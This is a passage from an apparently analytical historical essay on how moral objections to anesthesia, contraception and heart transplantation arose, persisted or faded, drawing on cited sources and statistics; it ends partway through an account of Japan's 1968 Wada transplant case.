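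After Morton's demonstration in Boston on October 16, 1846, doctors in Paris and London were using ether within about two months. Surgeons in Bern, Erlangen and Vienna first used it within five days of one another in late January 1847 (Schwarz, 1991, *The development of anesthesia in german-speaking regions in the 19th century*). Stockholm and Copenhagen followed in February (Secher, 1985, *The introduction of ether anaesthesia in the Nordic countries*). The Erlangen surgeon, Heyfelder, counted 330 operations under ether in his clinic in ten months, though 218 were tooth extractions (*Die Versuche mit dem Schwefeläther, Salzäther und Chloroform*, 1848).

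### Pain, danger and loss of control

Some eminent doctors thought surgical pain was useful, or at least unimportant. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh professor of midwifery who introduced chloroform in November 1847, collected their remarks in *Anaesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, etc* (1849). He reports that Bransby Cooper of Guy's Hospital believed pain prepared injured tissue to heal. The physiologist François Magendie told the French Academy of Sciences that it was "a trivial matter to suffer".

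Experience could test Cooper's claim. Simpson gathered hospital figures on amputations, and *Anæsthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform in Surgery and Midwifery*, a review from November 1849, reprinted them. Of 302 patients who had ether, 71 died, or 24 percent. In his comparison group from British hospitals, 183 of 618 died, or 30 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The death rate in Paris hospitals was 56 percent, so differences between hospitals mattered far more than any effect of ether. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that patients needed pain to recover, though they don't prove that ether saved lives.

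The danger of death was a better objection. The 1849 reviewer dismissed almost all the critics' other arguments but called this one "very serious". By then a Boston surgeon had collected reports of 15 deaths under chloroform. Most had happened during minor operations, and autopsies showed no consistent cause.

Charles Meigs, the professor who had praised labor pains, wrote that if he gave the drug to a thousand women in labor and killed one of them, he would wear sackcloth for the rest of his days. Simpson quoted the passage in *On the Use of Anæsthetics in Midwifery* (1849) and tried to answer it, but he had too few cases to refute it. His *Anæsthetic Midwifery* (1848) had reported about 150 deliveries under anesthesia. Two of the mothers died of puerperal fever, and he attributed no death to the drug. But if the drug killed one woman in a thousand, the chance of seeing no such death among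 150 would still be 86 percent. Pearce's figure of one chloroform death in 2,500 makes Meigs's fear look reasonable, although women in labor generally needed smaller doses than surgical patients.

Simpson pointed out that critics could also blame the drug unfairly. On November 8, 1847, days after Simpson discovered chloroform's effects, a hernia patient in Edinburgh died during surgery when the surgeon had cut only the skin. The patient had not been given chloroform, but the operation had very nearly been the first to use it.

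American physicians had learned not to relieve pain if doing so put life at any risk. Pernick (1983), in *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery*, argues that a new "conservative" school of medicine replaced this rule by weighing the risk of a drug against the suffering it would prevent. Anesthesia, better statistics on drug safety, competition from alternative healers, and public complaints that doctors were callous all encouraged the change. Pernick calls it a major revolution in medical decision making.

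Doctors who decided case by case did not give every patient an anesthetic. *Military Opposition and Religious Objections to Anesthetics, 1846-1848* (Swanson, Albin and colleagues, 2004) draws on Pernick's work to describe a common belief that young, healthy men did not need anesthesia or might be harmed by it. An operation without ether is therefore weak evidence that the surgeon opposed ether in general.

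John Porter, a US Army surgeon, doubted that any anesthetic was safe and banned them all in his commands. By contrast, the French and British armies in the Crimean War reported about 45,000 operations under chloroform and only one death from it. At Pearce's rate there should have been about 18, so army surgeons may have attributed some chloroform deaths to wounds. Even 18 deaths would have been few compared with those caused by wounds and surgery.

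Patients had a different worry. On December 28, 1846, a man refused ether from the London dentist James Robinson because he had heard that Robinson put people to sleep and then took out all their teeth. Robinson had given ether fewer than ten times, and nobody had yet died of it. Zuck concludes that the man feared what might happen to him while unconscious. By April 1847 an author named Hooper had proposed letting patients control the inhaler, which is the kind of response to resistance that Bauer had in mind.

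Some London doctors warned that women in labor would talk obscenely under chloroform. Simpson replied that neither he nor any colleague he asked had ever seen this happen. He suggested that the indecency was in the minds of the men who raised the subject.

### The dispute over religious opposition

In the King James Bible, God tells Eve that "in sorrow thou shalt bring forth children". Simpson published a pamphlet in December 1847 to answer people who thought this verse forbade painless labor. He argued that the Hebrew word translated as "sorrow" means toil, and that the Bible uses two other words for the pangs of childbirth. He also pointed out that God condemned Adam to eat bread in the sweat of his face. Anyone who took the curse literally, he argued, would have to forbid farmers to plow with oxen and doctors to postpone death.

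The pamphlet helped create a lasting story about religion and medicine. *Religion and Chloroform*, a note from 1879, reports a Sunday lecture in London that described how Simpson had used scripture against his critics. Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, called the religious opposition "no more than a myth of historiography". A second article in 1983 accepted that many people had objected on medical and moral grounds, but found almost no contemporary evidence of religious objections. On this account, Simpson prepared a defense against religious objections that never came, and historians mistook it for evidence that they had.

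Several religious leaders supported Simpson. Swanson and colleagues name Thomas Chalmers of the Free Church of Scotland and note that a daughter of the Archbishop of Canterbury had anesthesia in childbirth. Even BLTC Research, which compares the old defenders of pain with modern ones, concedes that Simpson tended to exaggerate religious hostility.

But two doctors writing in 1848 described religious objections among ordinary people. In *Remarks on Chloroform in Alleviating Human Suffering*, Bainbrigge said that he met such objections "almost daily" in Liverpool, chiefly from women, while the doctors who hesitated mostly worried about safety. Heyfelder wrote that some people considered painless childbirth an abomination, though the outcry was already dying down. In 1849, the editors of a Canadian medical journal asked Rabbi Abraham De Sola to interpret the verse for their readers (Cohen 1996,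 *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola*).

Bainbrigge and Heyfelder were both promoting anesthetics, and Bainbrigge took his reading of the Hebrew from Simpson, so he may have exaggerated too. But he wrote his pamphlet for women in Liverpool, and would have had little reason to spend most of his argument on a scruple none of them had. Farr makes a good case that the churches did not campaign against anesthesia. The case that women had no private scruples is weaker, because a woman who declined chloroform at home was unlikely to leave a record of her reasons.

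A 2016 analysis of the casebook of Edinburgh's maternity hospital found that doctors there gave significantly more anesthesia in the 11 months after Simpson's pamphlet than in the 11 months before it. The increase is consistent with the pamphlet having overcome religious objections, but use would probably have risen without it. The earlier period began around January 1847, when Simpson first tried ether in labor, and chloroform was available only for its last six weeks or so. Ether was bulky, and most doctors thought they needed an apparatus to give it. Simpson wrote that chloroform won over many doctors who had rejected ether for childbirth. The casebook can show how often doctors gave anesthesia, but not why they had given it less before.

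The most dramatic claim about religious resistance appears in Pearce's essay *The End of Suffering*, which says that Zurich outlawed anesthesia and that the city fathers called pain "a natural and intended curse of the primal sin". The essay cites no decree or date, and no source from the 1840s has turned up to support the story, though Swiss archives or newspapers might still contain one. Surgeons in Bern were using ether by January 1847, so Switzerland as a whole did not refuse anesthesia, but Zurich could still have banned it. The claim is not usable as evidence until someone finds the decree.

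### Why childbirth lagged behind surgery

Simpson reported that by October 1848, surgeons in Edinburgh had used anesthesia for almost a year in nearly all operations, except those on the mouth and throat and trivial procedures. The surgeon Joseph Lister wrote in 1862 that doctors in other parts of the United Kingdom still used it little because they feared deaths. The 1849 reviewer, however, thought that opposition in surgery was already minor, but that many eminent doctors still firmly opposed anesthesia in midwifery.

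One reason for the difference is that surgeons benefited too. An unconscious patient lies still, so the surgeon can work more slowly and carefully. A normal birth does not require the mother to lie still, and many doctors thought it best to interfere as little as possible. Meigs would not risk a life "merely to prevent the physiological pain", meaning pain that belongs to a healthy function of the body. His objection resembles the modern argument that people should accept less risk from an enhancement than from a treatment. But he said he might use chloroform if he had to turn a child in a difficult delivery.

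Doctors also had to consider the child. One critic suggested that giving ether to mothers might impair their children mentally, and that nobody would know for years. Simpson replied that all but one of the 150 babies had been born alive, and that the exception had died before labor began. His reply was reassuring about immediate harm, but the oldest of these children was not yet two, too young to rule out later impairment.

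The London physician John Snow did much to answer the doctors' worries about safety. Simpson put women fully to sleep, often for hours, with chloroform on a handkerchief. Snow usually waited until the second stage of labor and gave less, so many of his patients were conscious enough to push when asked. He also measured how different concentrations of vapor affected people. Francis Ramsbotham and William Tyler Smith, two prominent obstetricians who had opposed anesthesia in labor, changed their minds and worked with him. The doctors' caution may have encouraged a safer method, as Bauer's view would predict, but Snow had begun studying doses of ether for surgery before the quarrel over childbirth was well under way.

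On April 7, 1853, Snow gave chloroform to Queen Victoria for the birth of Prince Leopold. This probably influenced upper-class families in London more than anyone else, though popular accounts often credit her with making chloroform acceptable. Leading obstetricians had begun to change their minds before the birth, and few newspapers mentioned her anesthetic. Across all of Snow's surviving records, obstetric cases rose only from 1.8 percent of his practice before the birth to 2.3 percent after it, which could easily be chance. They rose more sharply from the year before the birth (2 of 462 patients) to the year after (16 of 487), but the year before was unusually low.

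Professional endorsement did not lead to widespread use. Few Victorian women gave birth in a hospital or with a physician present, so most had nobody to give them chloroform. Dodson thought its use was limited because doctors and the public believed that only exceptional labors called for it. He found nothing in the great obstetricians' teaching to justify that belief. By then, four decades had passed and doctors had used anesthetics in thousands of births.

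### What the case can support

Visible benefit is again the best supported of the eight factors, but the case of childbirth shows that it is not enough. Access also mattered, as did the benefit to the surgeon, which is not one of the eight. Nobody had to take ether, and no mass movement formed against it like the one against compulsory vaccination. The case of the patient who feared for his teeth suggests that trust in the provider mattered even when the benefit was obvious.

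Attitudes to pain may also have changed before ether arrived. *The secularization of pain* argues that pain had lost much of its religious meaning, and that patients and doctors had become confident that they could control nature. Brown (2022), in *Quiescent Bodies*, suggests that utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause, also prepared people to accept anesthesia. If they are right, ether spread quickly partly because it served a goal most people already accepted. An intervention with a more controversial goal might spread more slowly even if it worked just as well.

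The dispute over religious opposition weakens the popular use of anesthesia as an example of a moral objection that collapsed. Writers who use it this way rely heavily on Simpson's description of his opponents, and Simpson was making an argument from history too. He opened his 1849 book with a chapter on the foolish things people had said against vaccination, and he warned religious critics that such objections had "invariably" failed. He also wrote that nobody any longer dreamed of harm from vaccination. Four years later, Parliament made vaccination compulsory and an organized movement began to warn that it was harmful. If only a few people held the religious objection to anesthesia, its disappearance is poor evidence about what happens to a moral objection that millions of people hold.

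## Contraception: whether moral objections fade with use

Contraception is a better test than anesthesia of whether moral objections fade with use, because almost every Christian church taught that contraception was wrong until 1930. The Catholic Church still teaches this, yet most Catholics use contraceptives and see nothing wrong with them. Legislators, doctors, clergy and the public changed their minds at different times, and some never did.

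### A century of legal change

The Comstock Act of 1873 banned sending contraceptives, or information about them, through the US mail. Thompson's *Abortion, Contraception, and the Comstock Law’s Original Medical Exemption, 1873–1936* describes it as mainly a law about obscenity and sexual purity. Many states passed similar laws. Connecticut went further in 1879 and banned the use of contraceptives, even by married couples.

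These laws are a poor guide to what people did. White American women had about seven children on average in 1800 and fewer than four in 1900, so many couples must have been limiting their families by some means. Police often ignored violations, according to PBS, but the laws remained in place.

Courts weakened the laws against contraception in stages. In 1916 Margaret Sanger, who led the American birth control movement, opened a clinic in Brooklyn, and police arrested her. Her appeal led a New York court to permit contraception in 1918 "for the prevention or control of disease", as JURIST's *Legal History of Contraceptives* recounts. Sanger later arranged a test of the federal law. In January 1933 customs officers confiscated about 120 Japanese pessaries, a kind of diaphragm, that the physician Hannah Stone had imported. On December 7, 1936, in *United States v. One Package*, a federal appeals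 court ordered customs to return them. The Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *Tracing One Package* (2011) credits the ruling with legalizing contraception prescribed by doctors, but state bans remained.

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives because it violated a married couple's right to privacy. Congress removed contraceptives from the Comstock Act in 1971, and in 1972 *Eisenstadt v. Baird* gave unmarried people the same right to obtain them as married couples.

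The American Medical Association (AMA) moved faster than the legislators, accepting contraception as a proper part of medical practice in June 1937, six months after the *One Package* ruling. A Gallup poll from the same year, cited by the Catholic pro-choice magazine Conscience (2018), found that 73 percent of Americans wanted government clinics to provide birth control to married people. Most Americans therefore already approved when pollsters began to ask, almost 30 years before *Griswold*. Nobody measured how many had objected in 1873, so the polls cannot show how far opposition had fallen by then.

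### The churches divide in 1930

Anglican bishops condemned contraception at their Lambeth Conferences of 1908 and 1920. In 1930 they voted 193 to 67 to accept it for married couples in some circumstances, and most large Protestant churches later took a similar view. Pope Pius XI responded within months with the encyclical *Casti Connubii*, which denounced every form of birth control, as *The Billings Ovulation Method and Catholic Women’s Health Activism* explains. The encyclical also condemned eugenics, which many birth control advocates then supported.

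By the 1960s many Catholics expected their church to follow the Anglicans. In a July 1965 Gallup poll, 61 percent of American Catholics who knew of the ban thought the church would eventually approve birth control. Of these, 55 percent expected approval within five years and another 26 percent within ten. A papal commission recommended a change in 1966, but in 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on "artificial" methods in *Humanae Vitae*, allowing only natural ones such as abstaining on fertile days.

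The commission's dissenters had argued that approving contraception would mean admitting that the Holy Spirit had been with the Protestants in 1930. This was a reason to keep the ban whatever the merits of contraception, because reversing it would weaken the church's authority to teach on anything else. The Anglican bishops claimed less authority for their earlier rulings, so they could change them with less damage to their standing.

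### How most Catholics came to ignore the ban

The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass used national surveys to track white married Catholic women under 40. The share who did not follow the church's teaching on birth control rose from 30 percent in 1955 to 51 percent in 1965 and 68 percent in 1970. It grew by about two percentage points a year before 1965 and more than three a year afterward, even though *Humanae Vitae* appeared between the last two surveys.

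Jones's *People of All Religions Use Birth Control and Have Abortions* reports that by 2015–17, 99.0 percent of Catholic women had at some time used a method other than natural family planning. This figure overstates how many reject Church teaching on contraception, because it counts women who used a condom once. Jones's figures on current use are more informative. Among Catholic women at risk of an unintended pregnancy, 25 percent relied on sterilization, 25 percent on hormonal methods such as the pill, and 15 percent on long-acting methods such as intrauterine devices (IUDs). Burge's *Is Catholic teaching on birth control driving people from the pews?* reports that how closely Catholics follow the teaching seems to depend partly on how often they attend Mass.

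Catholic women in Ireland and elsewhere found ways to use the pill despite the church's ban. *The Contraceptive Pill in Ireland c.1964–79* describes a priest in Cork who would absolve women on the pill, and historians have found women in Quebec and the United States who sought out lenient confessors. Other women stopped telling the priest. Some doctors prescribed the pill to regulate menstrual cycles, which the church allowed. In 1979 the activist Frank Crummey joked that Ireland must have "the unhealthiest women in the world" if all 70,000 Irish women on the pill were taking it for that purpose.

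Catholics also found a justification within their religion, in the idea of personal conscience. *Debates on family planning and the contraceptive pill* reports that the Irish magazine *Woman's Way* discussed personal conscience in more detail after *Humanae Vitae*. A year before the encyclical, a young woman expecting her third child had told one of the magazine's reporters that she and her husband would "rather have the permission", but she did not say that they would obey if the church refused.

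The Catholic ban on contraception could survive because contraception is private. A priest can't tell who uses it, and a Catholic who does can keep attending Mass. Church members also don't vote on doctrine, so their disagreement with it puts little pressure on the pope to change it.

*Humanae Vitae* was a poor guide to Catholics' behavior, and the Catholics of 1965 were wrong to expect doctrine to follow what they and their neighbors wanted. An official position is a better guide to behavior when the institution also controls the supply. Ireland banned the sale of contraceptives from 1935 until 1979, and many Catholic hospitals still refuse to sterilize patients. Forecasters should therefore ask whether a church or medical society can stop people from getting an innovation, as well as whether it approves.

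### Moral approval since 2012

Gallup's *Americans, Including Catholics, Say Birth Control Is Morally OK* (2012) found that 82 percent of American Catholics and 89 percent of all adults considered birth control morally acceptable. The Pew Research Center also lets people answer that contraception is not a moral issue, and about half of Americans now do. Pew's *Few Catholics See Contraceptive Use as Morally Wrong* (2012) found that 15 percent of Catholics called it wrong, as did 27 percent of those who attend church weekly. The figure for all Catholics was 8 percent in a 2016 Pew survey, as the Jesuit magazine *America* reported, and 13 percent in March 2025, according to *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026). The share of Catholics who call contraception wrong is small and shows no clear trend.

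Most Catholics surveyed also want the church to allow birth control. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), 84 percent of U.S. Catholics held this view, as did 72 percent of weekly Mass-goers. Majorities agreed in all six Latin American countries covered by Pew's *Many Catholics in the U.S. and Latin America* (2024), from 63 percent in Brazil to 86 percent in Argentina.

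But approval can still fall. *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 83 percent of Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that birth control was morally acceptable, the lowest figure since Gallup began asking in 2012. The figure was 90 percent a year earlier and peaked at 92 percent in 2022. A seven-point fall is larger than chance would normally produce in a poll of 1,001 people. However, approval of gambling and of cloning animals also fell to record lows, so the drop may have little to do with contraception and instead reflect a stricter public mood or an unusually strict sample.

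The age pattern also fits poorly with the idea that familiarity reduces objections. Evans and Corichi found that 13 percent of adults under 30 called contraceptives morally wrong, compared with 5 percent of those 65 and over, even though the younger adults grew up with the pill and the oldest remember when it was new.

Widespread approval does not show that the objectors were mistaken. Paul VI held that every sexual act must remain open to conception, a principle that no experience could disprove. He also predicted that governments would impose contraception on their people. India sterilized more than eight million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure, and China began to limit many couples to one child soon afterwards. He was right about that danger, but it is a reason to forbid coercion rather than contraception. He also expected men to lose respect for women, which is much harder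 to test because women's education, pay and legal rights changed in the same decades.

### Testing the pill in Puerto Rico

The biologist Gregory Pincus and the gynecologist John Rock first tested hormones on Rock's patients in Boston. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Enovid* reports that they began with 27 women and expanded to 60, and that half dropped out because of side effects or the study's demands, which included collecting urine and taking daily temperatures. According to Blakemore, Pincus could have gone to jail under Massachusetts law, so he presented the work as a fertility trial.

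Contraception was legal in Puerto Rico, and officials there supported a larger trial because they were worried about poverty and population growth. The trial began in Río Piedras in April 1956 and filled quickly. Most women on the island relied on sterilization or abortion to limit their families, and PBS reports that they welcomed an alternative even though most were Catholic. Participants took 10 milligrams of G.D. Searle's Enovid, a dose the researchers later halved.

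The women knew the pill was supposed to prevent pregnancy. But the researchers did not tell them that the trial was an experiment or what the risks might be, according to Galter Health Sciences Library. US law did not yet require informed consent in drug trials. Edris Rice-Wray, the physician who ran the trial, found that the pill worked but that 17 percent of the women had nausea, headaches or other side effects. Pincus and Rock decided that these symptoms were largely psychosomatic (Proto 2006).

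About 800 women enrolled in the trial, but only 130 took the pill for a year or more. Most of the others quit because of side effects, according to *Las Borinqueñas*, a review in *Nature* of a play about the trial. Three women reportedly died, and nobody investigated their deaths.

A trial of this size could not have detected the most serious risk. In 1968 the British epidemiologists Martin Vessey and Richard Doll estimated that each year about one in 2,000 women on the pill was hospitalized with a blood clot in a vein, roughly ten times the rate among other women. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one case among 130 women taking the pill for a year would have been only about 6 percent, or somewhat higher counting the women who quit earlier. The FDA nevertheless approved Enovid as a contraceptive in 1960, and within two years a million women were taking it.

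Moral opposition therefore seems to have made the pill's testing worse. The Massachusetts law encouraged secrecy and helped push the research toward poor women who had few alternatives and little power to complain. Without the law, Pincus might still have chosen Puerto Rico, but he could have done the earlier work openly.

### The hearings and the leaflet

In 1969 the journalist Barbara Seaman collected reports of clots, strokes and depression in *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill*. Senator Gaylord Nelson opened hearings in January 1970 on whether doctors were warning women about such risks. He called physicians and scientists but no women who had taken the pill, and members of D.C. Women's Liberation interrupted the session to ask why. In a *Newsweek* poll at the time, about two-thirds of users said their doctors had never told them of any danger, and 18 percent of users had recently quit.

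The FDA then proposed a leaflet in every packet of pills. The AMA and the manufacturers objected that it would interfere with the relationship between doctor and patient, and the agency shortened the text considerably. From June 1970 the leaflet warned women that the pill could cause fatal clots and told them to ask their doctors for a booklet with more information. The FDA required a much more detailed leaflet in 1978.

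This case meets most of the conditions for resistance that carries information. The critics were right that users didn't know about a risk researchers had already measured, and the leaflet told users about it. The protest led fairly directly to the leaflet, despite the medical profession's objections. It is unclear how many deaths the leaflet prevented, because manufacturers were lowering doses in the same years.

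The protest did less to bring about the lower doses. In December 1969, a month before the hearings, British regulators had advised doctors to prescribe pills with less estrogen because reports of clots were more common with the stronger ones. Celso-Ramón García, who had worked on the Puerto Rican trials, kept returning to the island to examine the participants, and *In memoriam*, his obituary, credits this work with helping to identify rare side effects and lower the doses. Scientists would probably have made the pill safer without the protest, but they had not insisted on telling women about the risks.

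The critics who improved the pill were mostly people who might have used it. Seaman and the demonstrators wanted safe contraception and honest doctors, and they did not share the churches' objection. The churches opposed all contraceptives, so their objection could not have led to a better one.

### Japan's long delay

Japan approved the pill as a contraceptive only in June 1999, 39 years after the United States. Christians make up about 1 percent of Japan's population, so church doctrine cannot explain the delay.

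In the 1960s, health officials worried about the pill's side effects and its effect on sexual morals. Drug companies applied again with low-dose pills in 1990, but in 1992 the government delayed approval for fear that couples would stop using condoms and spread HIV. Some groups also earned money from the existing alternatives. Many doctors had income from abortion, which had been legal on broad grounds since the late 1940s, and midwives and family planning organizations sold condoms. This fits Mokyr's account, in which people resist innovations that would reduce their income, although the health worries may have been sincere too.

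In January 1999 the government approved the impotence drug Viagra after only about six months. Women's groups and female politicians pointed out the contrast with the pill, which the government then approved within months.

During the delay, doctors could still prescribe older, stronger pills for menstrual disorders, and hundreds of thousands of women took them, often as contraceptives. Japan had kept out the safer version while leaving the riskier one on sale, so the delay did not simply protect women from a dangerous early product. Twenty years after approval, only about 3 percent of Japanese women of reproductive age were using the pill, and condoms remained far more common.

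### Who must provide it, and who must pay

Conflicts over contraception now tend to be about whether other people must provide it. Rules under the 2010 Affordable Care Act required most employers' health plans to cover contraceptives, and Catholic dioceses and universities sued. In February 2012, 56 percent of Catholics told Gallup they sympathized with religious leaders in the dispute, though three months later 82 percent called birth control morally acceptable. Many Catholics evidently accepted contraception but objected to forcing a church to pay for it. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed some family-owned companies to refuse this coverage on religious grounds.

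Doctors and hospitals may also refuse to provide care they morally object to. *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* (Fiala, Arthur and Martzke, 2025) traces the legal right to refuse to Britain's 1967 Abortion Act. In 1973, months after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide, the United States passed similar rules called the Church Amendments, after Senator Frank Church. About 87 jurisdictions now have such rules for abortion, and some professionals also refuse to provide contraception or sterilization.

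Fiala and colleagues, who want to phase out these refusals, contrast them with the 1898 vaccination clause. That clause exempted parents from a state requirement for their own children, whereas a doctor who refuses a patient affects what care someone else can get. The contrast is fair, but it does not settle how far the law should go, because a refusal burdens a patient far more when it comes from the only hospital in town than when another doctor is nearby. The British Act at least requires objectors to help when the patient's life is in danger.

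The Comstock Act is also in dispute again over abortion, because it still bans mailing any article "designed, adapted, or intended for producing abortion". After the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion in 2022, some opponents argued that the Act forbids mailing mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, concluding in *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022) that mailing such drugs is legal if the sender does not intend anyone to use them unlawfully. Siegel and Ziegler's *Comstockery* traces the movement to revive the Act and questions its democratic legitimacy, since the public and the courts had turned against the Act's censorship by the 1930s.

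Some lawsuits over mifepristone seek to restrict access to the drug, and others seek to expand it. Louisiana's challenge to the federal rules on access reached the Supreme Court in May 2026 (KFF, *Louisiana v. FDA*, 2026). In July, another court ruled that the FDA's existing restrictions on the drug were unlawful (Gulf News, *US court rules abortion pill restrictions 'unlawful'*, 2026). At an appeals hearing in September, the government's lawyer avoided questions about whether patients should still be able to get the drug through telehealth (Henderson, *FDA Lawyer Leaves Door Wide Open for Mifepristone Restrictions*, 2026).

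Congress removed contraceptives from the Comstock Act in 1971, so enforcing the Act again would not ban the pill. But some abortion opponents believe that IUDs and emergency contraception can end a pregnancy, and they could try to apply the Act to those methods. An unenforced law can still matter if a later government or court decides to use it.

### Why this objection faded

The moral objection to contraception has faded among ordinary people, including most Catholics, but it persists in Catholic doctrine. Legal conflict recurs mainly when the state requires objectors to take part or when contraception is linked to abortion. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that contraception and divorce were the most widely accepted of nine behaviors across 25 countries.

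Familiarity alone cannot explain this. Abortion is also common and at least as old as contraception, yet 47 percent of Americans call it morally wrong, compared with 8 percent for contraceptives. The obvious difference is that people who oppose abortion believe it kills someone, whereas few people think a condom does. This suggests that moral objections last longer when they concern harm to others than when they concern only what users do with their own bodies.

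User control also mattered. Women could see for themselves that the pill was working, take it without a priest's knowledge and stop when they chose. Many stopped in 1970, which shows how quickly users can lose trust in a product they have already accepted. Cost and access mattered most where governments restricted the supply, as in Ireland and Japan.

In *Griswold*, the Supreme Court recognized a right to privacy that the Constitution does not mention, and it later based the right to abortion on the same idea. When the Court withdrew the abortion right in 2022, the majority wrote that contraception was unaffected, but Justice Clarence Thomas urged the Court to reconsider *Griswold*. Legal permission for contraception is therefore less secure than polls on its morality suggest.

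## Organ transplantation: whether law and institutions can secure consent

Unlike a woman on the pill, who needed nobody else to take part, a patient who needs a heart depends on a stranger's death, on the stranger's family, and on doctors willing to declare the stranger dead. Heart transplantation therefore shows how far laws and hospitals can win the consent of people who gain nothing from the operation.

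### A dead donor with a living heart

Kidney surgeons could often avoid the problem, because a living person can donate one kidney and stay healthy. A heart donor has to be dead, but the heart still has to work, and it deteriorates quickly once blood stops flowing. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* (Galeone, Luciani and Onorati, 2026) describes an experiment in which heart muscle contracted less strongly, and more of its cells died, after ten minutes of cardiac arrest. *Heart Donation and Preservation* (Hess, Ziegler and Kaczorowski, 2022) recommends that even a chilled heart reach the recipient within about four to six hours.

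When Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, South Africa had no law on brain death. A car had hit his donor, Denise Darvall, and a neurosurgeon certified that she could not recover. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009) describes how cautiously Barnard proceeded. He invited the state's forensic pathologist into the operating room, where the team switched off Darvall's ventilator and waited for her heart to stop. After five minutes without electrical activity in the heart, the pathologist pronounced her dead under the traditional definition of death. Barnard's assistants then opened her chest, connected her to a heart-lung machine and cooled the heart.

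Barnard's second transplant, a month later, caused more friction. The physician Raymond Hoffenberg was looking after the donor, Clive Haupt. He later told the medical anthropologist Margaret Lock that surgeons had been "hanging around" the intensive care unit, and that he had sent them away because his patient was not dead. Ino retells the interview in *Changes in newspaper coverage on transplants from brain dead donors*. Hoffenberg's complaint was about who decides whether a patient is dead, and it would have applied under any definition of death.

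In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed brain death, which it called "irreversible coma", as a second definition of death. Under this definition, surgeons could remove a heart before its blood supply stopped. In 1981 a US presidential commission accepted both definitions, so a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for states, contained the same rule, and most states adopted the act or something close to it during the 1980s.

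Doctors had hoped to keep such decisions to themselves. A bill introduced in Congress in February 1968 proposed a commission on the ethics of medical advances. Most of the medical witnesses opposed it, and one account calls Barnard's opposition "unqualified, almost nasty". The doctors lost that argument, and legislators, lawyers and philosophers helped settle the new definition of death.

Two states also accommodate people who reject brain death. New York's 1987 guidelines cover religious or moral objections, and a 1991 New Jersey law covers religious ones (Kato, 2013, *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death*). These provisions resemble the English conscience clause on vaccination, but here the objection can affect whether the objector is legally dead.

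### Why most hospitals stopped

Between 1968 and 1970, 64 surgical teams in 24 countries transplanted 166 hearts, according to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*. Only 30 of the patients lived for a year, and only 19 for two. Surgeons performed 102 of the operations in 1968, 48 in 1969 and 16 in 1970, the year the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium because of the poor results.

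The main obstacle was rejection, in which the immune system attacks tissue it recognizes as foreign, including a donated heart. The drugs used to prevent rejection in the 1960s weakened the immune system broadly, so they also left patients open to infection. Doctors could not easily tell rejection from infection. When shadows appeared on the lungs of Barnard's first patient, Louis Washkansky, the team thought he was rejecting the heart and suppressed his immune system further. He actually had pneumonia, and he died 18 days after the operation.

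Poor survival seems to explain the pause better than public opposition, which should have stopped hospitals whatever their results. Stanford and Cape Town, two of the four major centers that kept doing transplants through the 1970s, had done better than most. At Stanford, 35 percent of the first 20 patients survived for a year, about twice the worldwide rate, and in Cape Town four of the first ten lived for more than 18 months.

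Opposition mattered more in Britain. After several failed heart transplants, newspapers and other doctors attacked the surgeons, and the government's chief medical officer imposed a moratorium in 1973. *Follow Your Heart* (Park and English, 2023) reports that donations of both hearts and kidneys fell sharply. Kidney transplants were already an established treatment, so their results can't explain the fall in kidney donations. Distrust of heart transplants had apparently spread to kidney transplants.

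Terence English, the surgeon who revived the British program and co-wrote that account, also faced objections about money. A British Medical Association group asked whether the health service should spend so much on a few desperate patients. David Evans, a cardiologist at English's hospital, rejected the operation on moral and religious grounds. In 1979 English performed the first successful British heart transplant, on a man who lived for more than five years. A three-year official study later found that transplants lengthened and improved patients' lives, and the government agreed to pay for them in 1983, though Evans continued to speak against them for the rest of his life.

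By then rejection had become more manageable. In the early 1970s Philip Caves, a surgeon at Stanford, introduced a way to take tiny samples of a transplanted heart through a vein, so doctors could check the tissue directly for rejection. In 1980 Stanford began giving heart patients cyclosporine, a drug that blocks the activation of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the attack on foreign tissue, and has less effect on the rest of the immune system. US regulators approved it in 1983. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival rose from below 50 percent to over 80 percent after cyclosporine was introduced, and surgeons now transplant more than 5,000 hearts a year.

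Technical failure therefore explains most of the pause in most countries. Public distrust prolonged it in Britain, where English needed donors, colleagues and money as well as good surgery to end it.

### The Wada case

Japan's pause lasted much longer. On August 8, 1968, Juro Wada of Sapporo Medical University performed the country's first heart transplant, the thirtieth in the world. The donor was a 21-year-old student who had nearly drowned. The recipient, 18-year-old Nobuo Miyazaki, died after 83 days. Newspapers praised Wada at first, but other doctors soon asked whether the donor had really been dead and whether Miyazaki had needed a new heart.

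*和田心臓移植事件50年* (Muraoka 2019), written 50 years after the operation, summarizes the findings of an investigation by the Japan Federation of Bar Associations. The donor had revived in the ambulance, and the first doctor to treat him found his pulse and breathing almost normal. The hospital then sent him 40 kilometers to Sapporo, where Wada's heart surgeons took charge and kept anesthetists and nurses away. They gave him an anesthetic and a muscle relaxant, which the investigators took as a sign that he was still very much alive. His parents saw him on a heart-lung machine, believed that the surgeons were doing everything to save him, and agreed to donate his heart. The investigators concluded that the machine was there to prepare for the removal of the heart.

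Miyazaki's own physician said that he had one diseased valve, which surgeons could have replaced. Wada said that several valves had failed. The pathologist who examined Miyazaki's original heart received it with an aortic valve from someone with a different blood type.

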